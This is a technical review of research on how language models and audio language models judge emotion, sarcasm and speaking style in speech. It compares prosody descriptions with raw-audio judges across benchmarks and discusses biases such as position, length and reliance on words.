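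That is a sensible revision, but the same five labels would also fit a sad "yeah". The "very low" pitch variation may not mean much, since a single syllable leaves little time for pitch to vary.

The labels also depend on the comparison group. For MELD, which uses scenes from the sitcom *Friends*, Wu and colleagues compared each utterance with others by the same speaker when there were enough of them. For IEMOCAP, they compared it with utterances by speakers of the same gender, so a man with an unusually deep voice could get the label "very low pitch" when speaking normally. A voice assistant has the same problem with a new user because it has no earlier recordings of that person for comparison.

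Even with a good baseline, one label can fit several moods. People tend to get louder and higher in pitch both when they are delighted and when they are furious. Wu and colleagues tested a second version of the description that adds hand-written interpretations, most of which list several moods. Loud speech might mean "excitement, confidence, or urgency", and fast speech might mean excitement, urgency or nervousness. None of the interpretations mentions anger, although "angry" is one of the six answers the model can give on IEMOCAP.

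### Describing each vowel

A single average for a whole sentence hides any change within it. *VowelPrompt* (Wang, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) instead describes individual vowels, which carry much of a speaker's pitch and loudness. The method first matches the transcript to the recording to find where each vowel starts and ends. It then measures the vowel's pitch, loudness and length, whether the pitch rises or falls, and how much pitch and loudness vary. It adjusts these values for the speaker and the type of vowel, then sorts them into five levels. The resulting text might describe the vowel in "babe" as having very low pitch, very low volume and high duration.

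The table shows how both kinds of description affected emotion recognition when the model also had the preceding dialogue. The scores are weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each emotion, weighted by how common that emotion is. "Trained" means the researchers trained the model further on labelled lines from the same dataset.

| Model and dataset | Words only | With sentence description | With vowel descriptions |
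|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained, IEMOCAP | 53.6 | 58.5 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained, IEMOCAP | 49.5 | 53.9 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained, IEMOCAP | 70.3 | 71.7 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o, untrained, MELD | 63.6 | 57.9 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained, MELD | 42.1 | 42.6 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained, MELD | 67.4 | 67.1 | 69.6 |

### Untrained models

On IEMOCAP, which has clean studio recordings, both kinds of description helped the untrained models. Wu and colleagues had found a larger gain for Llama 3 8B, from 35.1 to 44.2. But Wang and colleagues got 49.5 from the same model without a description, so some of that gain may reflect a weak starting prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only 0.2 points, from 59.0 to 59.2.

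The hand-written interpretations raised the scores of the two smaller untrained models by about another point. This is weak evidence that these models make wrong inferences, since they did slightly better when a person had done part of the interpreting.

On MELD, the sentence descriptions made GPT-4o almost six points worse. The recordings include audience laughter and overlapping speakers, which probably spoiled many of the measurements. To check this, Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the five measurements alone. With every emotion weighted equally, the classifiers' average F1 was 0.15 on MELD, against 0.14 for random guessing. The measurements were nearly useless before any language model received them, but they still influenced GPT-4o's answers.

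In *Unsupervised Emotion Pattern Discovery in Long-Form Speech*, Manco, Anglani and colleagues (2026) also compared words, described voices and raw audio, but without human emotion labels for the podcast they analysed.

### Trained models

Training helped far more than any description. It raised Llama 3's words-only score on IEMOCAP by about 21 points, and vowel descriptions then added about 3. On MELD, sentence descriptions didn't help the trained model, while vowel descriptions added about 2 points.

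In the comparison between the trained models, differences in training could account for some of the apparent benefit of describing vowels. Wang and colleagues seem to have reused their words-only and sentence-description scores from Wu and colleagues, because the scores match to two decimal places. Wu and colleagues had published those scores for slightly different versions of Llama.

Wang and colleagues also report a result on EmoDB, a German dataset, that is hard to believe. Actors in EmoDB speak the same ten sentences in different emotions, so the words should give almost no clue to the emotion. Yet untrained GPT-4o scored 64.9 from transcripts alone and 69.9 with vowel descriptions. Something other than the words must have revealed the answers, and the five-point gain is difficult to interpret until we know what it was.

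The gain from descriptions may also shrink in larger models. Hu and Choi used descriptions that follow the SpeechCueLLM scheme, and only the two smaller of their trained Llama models did noticeably worse without them. They suggest that the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, can recover some of the missing prosody from patterns in the language, which would mean it is only inferring how the line was probably spoken.

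Hu and Choi made that comparison only for emotion names, not for their ratings of valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control the speaker seems), so there is no direct evidence that the descriptions improved those ratings. Even with descriptions, their models fell well short of the earlier system trained on recordings on both arousal and dominance. Their best agreement coefficient for dominance was 0.44, compared with 0.60 for that system. Hu and Choi suspect that the labels lose acoustic information, but noisy human ratings and wrong inferences could also contribute.

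Trained models may not work as well on new material either. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on MELD and tested it on IEMOCAP, the version with vowel descriptions scored 51.8, compared with 73.0 when the training data also came from IEMOCAP. A developer who trained a judge on one set of acted dialogues would need to test it again on conversations with real customers.

### How much information each step loses

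Wu and colleagues tested several systems on IEMOCAP without giving them the transcript. The results, put in order, give a rough idea of how much is lost at each step.

| Input | System | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The recording | Trained speech model | 52.3 |
| Five measurements, as numbers | Small trained classifiers | 32.0 |
| Five measurements, as labels | Small trained classifiers | 31.3 |
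| Five measurements, as labels | Language model | 27.9 |
| None | Random guessing | 16.7 |

Most of the loss, about 20 points, comes from reducing the recording to five measurements. This figure is probably too high, because the speech model began as a speech recognizer and may have used some of the words. Replacing the measurements with labels lowers the score by less than a point. The language model scores about 3 points below classifiers given the same labels, and this gap is the closest thing here to a direct measure of wrong inference.

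More detail seems to help. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on the sound measurements for individual speech segments, and it scored 48.5 on IEMOCAP. This is only roughly comparable with the other study's 32.0, because the two studies may not have used exactly the same emotion labels. Using more levels per measurement helped less. With prompting and no training, the score rose from 57.5 with two levels to 60.7 with five, then fell to 59.2 with eight.

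These results suggest that lost detail is a bigger problem than faulty reasoning, at least when the model has only the description. But a judge also has the speaker's words, and must decide whether to trust them or the description when the two conflict.

### When the words and the description disagree

High pitch and loudness could lead a model to mistake anger for joy. In Wu and colleagues' trained Llama 2 this almost never happened, because the words usually made the emotion clear. The model labelled 0.4% of angry or frustrated lines as happy or excited from the words alone, and 0.7% when it also had descriptions of the voice. The opposite mistake rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. These changes involve only a few lines, but both are in the direction one would expect from ambiguous labels. The clearest benefit was on neutral lines, where accuracy rose from 74.8% to 79.8%. The descriptions seem to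 have helped the model recognize when a speaker was expressing little emotion.

Wang and colleagues tested the conflict more directly by giving a trained model happy and sad lines from IEMOCAP, each paired with vowel descriptions from lines with the opposite emotion.

| Words | Description | Labelled happy | Labelled sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | Happy | 81.3% | 18.7% |
| Happy | Sad | 54.2% | 45.8% |
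| Sad | Sad | 27.5% | 72.5% |
| Sad | Happy | 51.0% | 49.0% |

The swap changed the balance of verdicts by 24 to 27 percentage points, so the model was using the descriptions. But when the two sources disagreed, its verdicts split about evenly. That is poor for a judge of delivery, which should follow the voice when somebody says cheerful words in a miserable tone. Happy and sad are also fairly easy to tell apart, because happy speech is usually louder and livelier. Wang and colleagues did not try happy and angry, whose descriptions would be more alike.

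In another test, on MELD, they swapped vowel descriptions between unrelated utterances during training. The score fell from 68.9 to 41.7, far below the 67.4 they report for a model trained on words alone. Random descriptions gave 44.1. A model that used the descriptions reliably would have learned to ignore irrelevant ones and scored about as well as the model trained on words alone.

Wang and colleagues also shuffled the words of the transcript, which lowered the score by only about 2 points. They conclude that the model relies mainly on the vowel descriptions. But shuffling leaves every word in the prompt, and each vowel description also names the word containing the vowel, so this test is weak evidence that the words were unimportant.

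Small measurement errors did much less harm than completely wrong descriptions. When Wang and colleagues shifted the boundaries of 15% of the vowels by half of each vowel's length, the score fell by only half a point.

Hu and Choi found a similar weakness when they gave a trained model emotion ratings for the earlier lines of a conversation. True ratings improved its performance. When the model received its own earlier predictions instead, its agreement with people on valence fell from 0.78 to 0.54. The two tests differed only in the accuracy of the ratings, so the drop came from wrong ratings that the model did not discount.

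### Explanations that sound right

A written explanation does not reliably show whether a model used the description of a voice well. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a speaker urges someone they call "babe" to be more positive, and the model labels the speaker as frustrated. Its explanation cites "very high pitch slopes and variation" in words such as "got", but the description lists only moderate pitch variation for the vowel in "got". The explanation also leaves out the very low, very quiet vowel in "babe", which fits less easily with frustration.

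Four people rated 200 explanations from each model for coherence, consistency and use of the vocal evidence. The average was 3.8 out of 5 with vowel descriptions and 3.1 with sentence descriptions. People found the more detailed explanations more convincing, but a convincing explanation may not be the real reason for a verdict. Asking for explicit reasoning made little difference to accuracy on MELD. With ordinary training, the score was 69.8 with reasoning and 69.6 without; after a further round of reinforcement learning, it was 69.0 with reasoning and 69.9 without.

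### Giving the judge a label for sarcasm

In ParaS2S, classifiers identify emotion and sarcasm first, so the judge does not have to infer them from pitch and speed. Yang and colleagues trained the classifiers using a method they call PolyTone, in which recordings repeat the same sentence in different styles. This prevents a classifier from getting the label right by learning which words usually sound sarcastic. They produced 10,000 synthetic recordings each for emotion, sarcasm, age and gender.

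The judge scores a spoken exchange in three steps:

1. Whisper transcribes the user and the assistant.
2. The classifiers label the user's voice, and an audio language model, told to ignore the words, describes the tone of the reply.
3. GPT-4.1 reads all of this text and scores how well the reply fits, from 1 to 5.

Under the scoring guide, a reply to a sarcastic compliment can get a 5 if it recognizes the sarcasm and offers reassurance or asks what went wrong. It gets a 4 if its words are right but its tone adds nothing, and a 1 if it is a cheerful thank-you.

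Yang and colleagues compared the scores with those of three expert raters, using 200 prompts per category and several replies to each. The table shows the correlations for emotion and sarcasm and the average over all four categories.

| Judge and information | Emotion | Sarcasm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio judge (OpenAI's gpt-audio) | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Text judge, classifiers trained without repeated sentences | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
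| Text judge, PolyTone classifiers | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Text judge, true user labels | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Text judge, true user labels, no description of the reply's tone | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Replacing PolyTone labels with true labels shows how much harm comes from wrong labels alone. The correlation rises by about 0.08 for emotion and sarcasm, but by only 0.04 for age and 0.02 for gender, which are easier to classify. PolyTone recovers some of what ordinary training loses.

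Even with classifier labels, the text judge agreed with human raters more than the audio judge did. Yang and colleagues report that the audio judge often guessed the tone from the words. The comparison somewhat favours the text judge because its classifiers were trained on synthetic speech similar to the test speech, though with different topics and speakers. The experts who rated the replies had also designed the scoring guide. This is less of a concern because ten outside listeners who had not seen the guide later ranked a set of assistants in nearly the same order as the judge.

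The last row of the table matters most for judging how a reply sounds, because it shows that the average correlation is still 0.76 without any description of the reply's voice. Most of the agreement therefore comes from checking the reply's words against the user's true label, which is the easier of the two judging tasks. The test also included deliberately bad replies, which raise the correlation because almost any judge can recognize them.

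A better test of the reply's voice used four speech programs to read out the same replies. The text judge, given true user labels, ranked the programs in the same order as the experts. But the experts' average scores ranged from 3.97 to 4.47, while the judge's ranged only from 4.46 to 4.65. A short description of tone was enough to rank the programs correctly, but more than half of the difference that people heard was lost.

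The kind of description also mattered. When Yang and colleagues gave the judge an emotion label for the reply instead of the tone description, the average correlation fell to 0.73, lower than with no description at all. They point out that an assistant can sound reassuring, apologetic or professional, and none of these is a basic emotion. Even the best label available to an emotion classifier may therefore fit the voice poorly and mislead the judge.

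ParaS2S is the only experiment here that tests sarcasm directly, and its sarcastic users are synthetic voices generated from instructions. Its text model is also given the word "sarcastic" and a rule for handling it. In the other experiments, models interpret measurements, but only to judge emotion. It therefore remains untested whether a text model could recognize sarcasm from a description of pitch, loudness and speed.

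The SpeechCueLLM labels are probably too coarse to separate sarcastic lines from sincere ones. If a measurement follows a bell curve, "medium" covers a range of about 1.35 standard deviations. In the sitcom clips that Chen and colleagues measured, even the best acoustic marker of sarcasm differed by less than half a standard deviation between sarcastic and sincere lines. A typical sarcastic line and a typical sincere one could easily get the same label, and a model couldn't then use that label to tell them apart.

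## Do judges that receive the audio do better?

In tests by Chandra and colleagues, the audio judge did about as well overall as the transcript judge and worse than TRACE. Other studies are more favourable to audio judges, especially those that rank whole systems.

### Agreement with people on speaking style

In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave four voice systems two tasks. In the first, each system had to say 20 sentences in a requested style, such as stressing a particular word, sobbing, or changing volume partway through. In the second, it played both roles in 20 scenes and had to choose a fitting style itself. In each task, four people rated the style of the results from 1 to 5, as did two audio judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro (released in 2025) and GPT-4o Audio (2024).

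The table shows the average correlation between the scores of two raters, across the 80 recordings in each task.

| Raters compared | Requested styles | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.596 | 0.253 |
| A person and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.640 | 0.319 |
| A person and GPT-4o Audio | 0.355 | 0.305 |

Gemini agreed with individual people slightly more than they agreed with each other. Because one person's ratings are noisy, even a perfect judge would not reach 1. If the raters' errors are independent, one rater's correlation with the consensus of a very large panel is roughly the square root of the correlation between two raters, or √0.596 ≈ 0.77 for requested styles. Dividing the judge's correlation by this number estimates how well the judge would match the same consensus:

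0.640 / 0.77 ≈ 0.83 for Gemini and 0.355 / 0.77 ≈ 0.46 for GPT-4o Audio.

By this estimate, Gemini was a slightly better rater than a typical person, and GPT-4o Audio was much worse. For role-play, the estimates are about 0.50 for one person, 0.63 for Gemini and 0.61 for GPT-4o Audio, but people agreed so little with each other on role-play that matching them is a weak standard.

Some of this agreement may come from the words. A recording got the lowest score for requested style if the system said the wrong text, and two of the systems sometimes read the word "sigh" aloud instead of sighing. A judge given only the transcript could have caught both faults, but Chiang and colleagues did not test such a judge.

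The judges were also unreliable at judging whether a recording was good enough, despite their high correlation with human ratings. Human raters accepted 43% of GPT-4o mini Audio's role-play dialogues as sounding like a real conversation between people, while the GPT-4o Audio judge accepted 96%. Gemini was too harsh on the weakest systems, accepting 1% of Step-Audio's dialogues when human raters accepted 25%.

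In the other strong result, Manakul and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between an audio judge's ranking of the 13 SpeakBench systems and the human ranking. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) three times for each pair, asking once about only the words, once about tone and expression, and once about how clear and natural the speech was. They then took the majority verdict. A single general prompt gave a correlation of 0.85. Using three prompts instead of one raised GPT-4o Audio's correlation from 0.73 to 0.80.

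### Accuracy on individual recordings

The same study shows how much worse an audio judge can be at individual comparisons. Manakul and colleagues gave pairs of clips to GPT-4o Audio and asked it a narrow question about each pair. The table compares its accuracy with that of two people who answered the same questions. Guessing would score 50%.

| Question | Basic prompt | Clips joined, with four examples | People |
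|---|---|---|---|
| Do the pronunciations match? | 46.0% | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| Which clip is faster? | 46.9% | 55.3% | 77.8% |
| Is it the same speaker? | 61.5% | 70.0% | 83.0% |
| Which English clip sounds more natural? | 70.5% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Which Mandarin clip has better quality? | 70.5% | 74.5% | 78.0% |
| Which Thai clip has better pronunciation? | 65.5% | 64.0% | 77.5% |

With the basic prompt, the model received each clip as a separate file, with text in between. Manakul and colleagues also tried joining the two clips into one recording with an audible break, which perhaps makes them easier to compare. Joining the clips raised average accuracy from 60.2% to 65.4%. Adding four solved examples, also joined into one recording, raised it to 66.9%. Adding four examples without joining any clips left it at 60.2%.

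Joining may not help everywhere. Jeon and colleagues tried it on ParaPairAudioBench and saw no substantial difference in accuracy. Manakul and colleagues also compared more than a dozen set-ups on the same clips, so their best result is probably slightly inflated.

Adding the correct transcript to the basic prompt raised accuracy on pronunciation to 63.0% but lowered accuracy on speed to 39.1%. Knowing which word to expect helps in checking its pronunciation, but not in judging which clip is faster.

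### Choosing a winner when there isn't one

ParaPairAudioBench has 5,175 pairs of clips covering speaking style, speed, emphasis, age and gender. Six people rated 250 of the pairs for comparison. The table shows accuracy in percent, and its last two columns split Gemini's results into pairs where one clip was better and pairs where the correct answer was a tie.

| Criterion | People | GPT-4o Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini, winner | Gemini, tie |
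|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 85.7 | 36.4 | 48.5 | 79.0 | 18.0 |
| Speed | 91.0 | 77.6 | 88.9 | 88.9 | – |
| Emphasis | 85.7 | 43.8 | 49.7 | 82.3 | 19.3 |
| Age | 52.7 | 34.9 | 56.5 | 77.5 | 35.5 |
| Gender | 80.7 | 39.3 | 64.2 | 84.9 | 43.4 |
| Average | 79.2 | 46.4 | 61.5 | – | – |

Gemini usually picked the better clip when one clip was better, and most of its errors were on ties. About half of the style and emphasis pairs were ties, so a program that always answered "tie" would beat Gemini on both, scoring 50.0% on style and 51.7% on emphasis.

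Both models judged speaking speed far better than GPT-4o Audio did in the tests by Manakul and colleagues. This is probably because those tests used ordinary readings by the same speaker, with small differences in pace, whereas ParaPairAudioBench uses recordings that people made at deliberately different speeds. The speed pairs also included no ties.

Jeon and colleagues conclude that audio judges rely heavily on the words when judging style. Gemini was right on 83.8% of style pairs when both clips had the same words, but only 36.6% when the words differed. People scored about 86% when the words were the same and 85% when they differed.

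Ties probably explain most of that drop, however. If *s* is the share of style pairs with the same words, Gemini's overall accuracy gives

83.8*s* + 36.6(1 − *s*) = 48.5, so *s* ≈ 0.25.

Only a quarter of the style pairs had the same words, and Gemini was more accurate on those pairs than on style pairs with a winner overall. Gemini did so badly on ties that few of the same-word pairs can have been ties. If none were, its accuracy on the different-word pairs with a winner would be about 74%. The difference in wording would then explain about 10 points of the accuracy gap between same-word and different-word pairs, and ties would explain the rest. A counterfactual audit, such as the one Miller and colleagues ran, is a better test of how much a judge relies on words.

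### Position and length

Many audio judges favour a clip because of its position in the prompt. Manakul and colleagues asked GPT-4o Audio which of two clips was faster, presenting each pair in both orders. It chose the second clip both times in 49.2% of pairs. When it judged spoken chatbot answers, however, the order did not change 89.8% of its verdicts. The bias was stronger when the two clips were closer in quality.

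Which clip position a judge favours varies by model. In ParaPairAudioBench, Qwen2.5-Omni favoured the first clip on all five criteria. SpeechJudge-7B, a model trained to judge how natural speech sounds, favoured the second so strongly that its accuracy was 29.4 points higher when the correct clip came second. Running every comparison in both orders exposes this bias but doubles the number of comparisons. A developer can then count contradictory verdicts as ties.

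Length is harder to correct for because people also tend to prefer longer answers. Manakul and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as equally good, but where one was at least five tokens (short pieces of text) longer. All the audio judges they tested chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one.

In MTalk-Bench, Du and colleagues measured how often judges chose the longer of two spoken replies. People did so 56.5% of the time, Qwen-Omni-Turbo 58.6%, GPT-4o Realtime 57.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.0%. Du and colleagues conclude that LLM judges have a stronger length bias than people do, but Gemini chose the longer reply less often than people did, and the difference for GPT-4o is too small to mean much.

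A more controlled experiment in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* suggests that judges respond to fuller wording more than to duration. Five audio judges compared spoken versions of a simple sentence and a wordier one with the same meaning. On average, they preferred the wordier version 71% of the time, counting a tie as half, compared with 55% for people. Padding the simple version with silence or saying it twice did not make the judges prefer it more often. The judges included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026.

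### How a weak judge can produce a good ranking

A simple calculation shows how far individual errors cancel out in a ranking. Suppose one assistant gives the better reply in every pair, and the judge recognizes this 60% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that the better assistant wins a majority of 100 pairs is

Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.97, summing from *k* = 51 to 100,

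where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs out of 100. The judge gets 40 pairs wrong on average, but the worse assistant wins a majority only about 2% of the time. In the remaining 1%, the two assistants win 50 pairs each.

Real assistants are rarely that far apart. Let *w* be the share of pairs in which the better assistant really gives the better reply, and *a* the judge's accuracy. The judge then chooses the better assistant with probability

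*q* = *wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*) = ½ + 2(*w* − ½)(*a* − ½).

If *w* and *a* are both 0.6, *q* is only 0.52. Over 100 pairs, the better assistant would win a majority about 62% of the time, and getting back to 97% would take roughly 2,400 pairs. This fits Du and colleagues' finding in MTalk-Bench that audio judges agreed well with people when the assistants differed greatly in quality, but much less when they were close in quality.

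The 13 systems in SpeakBench were fairly easy to rank because they range from early research models to commercial products, and each appears in about 78 of the 508 comparisons. A high correlation there doesn't mean the same judge could choose between two good candidates for release.

More comparisons help only if the judge's errors don't consistently favour one system. Suppose the better assistant gives short answers, the other gives wordy ones, and the judge's preference for wordiness lowers *q* from 0.52 to 0.49. With 10,000 pairs, the judge would then favour the worse assistant overall about 98% of the time, and adding more pairs would make this wrong result look more certain.

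Manakul and colleagues argue that length bias did little harm to their ranking of spoken chatbot answers because it mostly affected close pairs and did not favour particular models, though that may not hold elsewhere. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* also found that all five judges preferred a clip to a quieter copy of it. People did too, so loudness could distort a human panel's ranking as well as an automatic one.

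MTalk-Bench seems to contain a real example of such a bias. The table shows the correlation, calculated from the published scores, between how Gemini 2.5 Pro and humans ranked ten assistants and a set of human replies.

| Method | Content | Paralinguistics |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Checklist | 0.95 | 0.42 |

Gemini's rankings of the systems closely matched people's on content, but much less closely on paralinguistics. Two assistants account for most of the disagreement. People ranked Kimi-Audio eighth of eleven in pairwise comparison and ninth on the checklists, while Gemini ranked it first and second, respectively. Gemini ranked Qwen-Omni-Turbo ninth by both methods, while people ranked it second in pairwise comparison and first on the checklists. These errors are unlikely to be due to chance because they recur in two separate sets of judgments. GPT-4o Realtime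 gave Kimi-Audio the same ranks as Gemini did, so averaging the two judges would not have corrected them.

### Judges trained for the task

Training can greatly improve an audio judge on the kind of speech it was trained on. Ge and colleagues built SageLM by training Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open audio model from 2025, on about 317,000 comparisons of content and 4,270 of delivery. The comparisons included written reasons as well as labels. The table shows accuracy at picking the reply with the right kind of voice from synthetic test pairs.

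| Required voice | Before training | SageLM |
|---|---|---|
| An emotion named in the request | 39.5% | 95.8% |
| Male or female | 40.9% | 98.6% |
| A cartoon character | 43.4% | 99.3% |
| An emotion implied by the request | 35.1% | 97.3% |
| Emotion and gender together | 28.4% | 82.7% |

These pairs were much easier than most real comparisons. For example, Ge and colleagues created the wrong answer for a happy reply by using a neutral voice or one with a negative emotion, such as sadness. They generated the test pairs the same way as the training pairs, so SageLM may have learned how particular speech programs produce each emotion.

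It is also unclear what a program would score by always giving the same answer. The published recipe mixes pairs with two, one and no correct voices in a ratio of 8:1:1, so always answering "tie" would be right 90% of the time. The order of those numbers may be a mistake, because the surrounding text describes pairs with one right and one wrong voice. If those pairs made up 80% of the test, the best constant answer would score about 40%, close to the untrained model's results.

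SageLM's headline 82.8% agreement with people is for content, not delivery, and includes half credit for cases where only SageLM or only the human raters called a tie. Without half credit, its accuracy on content averages 71.3%, ten points higher than GPT-4o judging Whisper transcripts. On the real replies from Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, SageLM scored 81.0%, while Whisper's errors limited the transcript judge to 53.8%, so audio can help a judge assess even the words.

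Judges that receive audio still need training data on delivery. When Ge and colleagues trained a smaller version of SageLM on content alone, its accuracy on delivery fell from 37.8% to 30.0%. Adding delivery comparisons to the training data raised it to 93.4%. SageLM receives the user's request as text, so it can judge how a reply sounds but not whether the reply suits the way the user spoke.

Ge and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct verdicts, was less effective for their purpose than training on written reasons. In 39 of 100 cases they checked, the model trained by reinforcement learning gave an explanation that contradicted its score. They note that WavReward, another trained judge for spoken dialogue, did better with reinforcement learning than with a lighter form of training on examples. They found the same when they measured exact scores,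 but training on written reasons worked best for choosing between two replies.

A trained judge may perform poorly outside its speciality. SpeechJudge-7B averaged only 33.8% on ParaPairAudioBench, the lowest of the five models tested, although it was trained from the same Qwen model as SageLM. Manakul and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with MOSANET+, a small program that predicts listeners' quality ratings. It beat GPT-4o Audio by 14 points on English speech and 3 on Mandarin, but was slightly behind on Thai.

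### Newer models

The most recent published tests cover Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both available by July 2026. Audio models released since then seem to have no published judging scores yet.

The best test of whether these models can judge sound is one where the words don't reveal the answer. In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked judges to listen to an English recording and choose which of two Japanese versions matched it better. Both versions have the same words, so a judge given only the transcripts could only guess. Most of the 290 test pairs had three human raters, all native Japanese speakers. The table shows how often each judge chose the version that most raters preferred.

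| Judge | All pairs | Raters largely agreed | Raters were split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B (2025) | 57.2% | 61.2% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 62.4% | 67.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 67.6% | 74.1% | 58.3% |
| SpeechCritic, best trained version (2026) | 73.9% | 85.9% | 56.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.3% on a slightly smaller set of 272 pairs. A randomly chosen rater would match the majority 85.8% of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because the rater's own vote counts towards the majority. The margin of error for each model is about 5 points, so the order of the newer Gemini models is uncertain. But all three Gemini models scored clearly above 50%, so they got useful information from the sound.

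Newer models still call fewer ties than people do. Huo and colleagues also asked for separate verdicts on the speaker's voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio defects. People called 55.1% of these comparisons ties, while Gemini 3.1 Pro called only 19.8% ties. On emotion, the figures were 25.4% and 3.1%. Among the models, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average F1 across these aspects, at 48.6, compared with 42.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 39.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Human raters reached about 79.

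SpeechCritic reduces the problem by giving measurements to Gemini 3.1 Pro along with the recordings. Huo and colleagues measured differences between the two versions, such as in duration and emotional energy. They used 315 human-labelled pairs to estimate how often people choose the first version, the second or a tie for a difference of a given size. Gemini receives these probabilities as hints and may overrule them. The hints raised its F1 on the separate aspects from 42.3 to 48.5 but made no detectable difference to its overall verdicts. Huo and colleagues found no automatic quality score good enough to provide a hint about audio defects. They rejected DNSMOS, which TRACE uses, and two similar programs.

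They then had Gemini label more than 10,000 further pairs using these hints, and trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the results. The best version of this small open model matched or slightly exceeded Gemini 3.1 Pro on overall verdicts. On a separate public set of Spanish dubbing, two Spanish-trained versions had an average F1 of about 39 across the individual aspects, compared with 40 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and at least 57 for people.

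Other tests also suggest that results depend more on the aspect being judged than on how new the model is. In *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), agreement between Gemini 3.5 Flash and people, measured by Kendall's tau, ranged from about zero to 0.5 across aspects of speech such as pronunciation, intonation, stress and emotion. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the model and people order three pairs in four the same way, and zero means that they do so for half of the pairs.

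*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared judges with people on 209 sessions with voice agents that can listen and speak at the same time. Gemini 3.5 Flash's correlation with human raters came within 0.07 of the correlation between the raters themselves on four of eight aspects, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on five. Gemini 3.5 Flash's largest shortfall, 0.26, was on audio clarity. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave clarity an average score of 2.81 out of 5 in sessions that people rated between 4 and 5 on average. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore produce much lower clarity scores even if the agents hadn't changed.

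## Do audio judges use what they hear?

An audio judge could transcribe the speech and grade only the words, in which case it would work like a transcript judge but cost more to run. Its accuracy on ordinary recordings would not reveal this, because the words and the voice often support the same verdict. Heavy reliance on words is plausible because many audio language models began as text models and were already skilled with text before they learned to process sound.

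A useful test must separate the words from the voice more cleanly than ParaPairAudioBench does, and other researchers have designed tests to do this.

### Neutral words in an emotional voice

LISTEN is a set of 7,939 multiple-choice questions about the emotion in short clips. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, built it around four conditions:

- The words are neutral but the voice is not. An actor says "Kids are talking by the door" angrily.
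- The words and the voice agree. A frustrated speaker asks "What the hell is this?"
- The words and the voice conflict. A sitcom character says "You're right, the party's fantastic" in an angry tone.
- There are no words, only sounds such as laughs and sighs.

The table shows the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro in percent. The last column gives the constant-answer baseline for the questions with audio.

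| Condition | Text only | Audio only | Text and audio | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 96.6 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 16.9 |
| Words and voice agree | 38.8 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 26.5 |
| Words and voice conflict | 31.8 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 39.0 |
| No words | – | 15.7 | – | 32.6 |

In two conditions the correct answer depends on the input, so the text column needs careful reading. The correct answer from text is always "neutral" for neutral words, and for sarcastic lines it is the emotion the words literally express.

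When the words were neutral, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the audio was about twice the constant-answer baseline, so it got some information from the voice. But it labelled 43% of the angry recordings and 55% of the sad ones "neutral". It recognized only 8% of the surprised ones and most often labelled them "happy".

Qwen2.5-Omni shows the clearest sign of relying on words. Adding a transcript lowered its accuracy on the same clips from 34.0% to 19.8%, even though the recordings already contained the words. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with the transcript, so not every model has this problem.

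On the sarcastic clips, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the constant-answer baseline with audio alone and slightly above it with text added. With at most 381 questions, the margin of error is about 5 points, so neither score clearly differs from the baseline. Chen and colleagues found that the models often noticed a conflict but chose "ridicule" or "frustration" for most of these clips, whatever the emotion was. On the line about the party, one model missed the conflict and answered "excitement" instead of "anger".

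Chen and colleagues conclude that audio models "transcribe" more than they listen. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also answered "neutral" for most of the laughs and sighs, where no neutral words could have misled it. Some of its errors on spoken sentences may therefore occur because it recognizes vocal emotion poorly and defaults to "neutral", rather than because it favors words over voice.

The labels are also a problem in the condition where words and voice agree. *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (2026) points out that the text questions in this condition reuse labels that people assigned after hearing or watching the performance. A model could read the words sensibly and still be marked wrong. LISTEN also has no human scores for comparison, so it is unclear how many of its emotions a listener would recognize.

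### Removing the voice or the words

How much an audio judge relies on words depends partly on the recording. In *OmniVox* (2025), Murzaku and Rambow tested older models on IEMOCAP's studio scenes and MELD's sitcom scenes, with three preceding turns for context. On IEMOCAP, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 of 49.9 from audio and 44.2 from text, so it must have used the sound. On MELD's noisier recordings, it scored 48.9 from audio and 62.8 from text. GPT-4o Audio's F1 on IEMOCAP fell from 51.8 to 47.6 when it received a transcript along with the recording.

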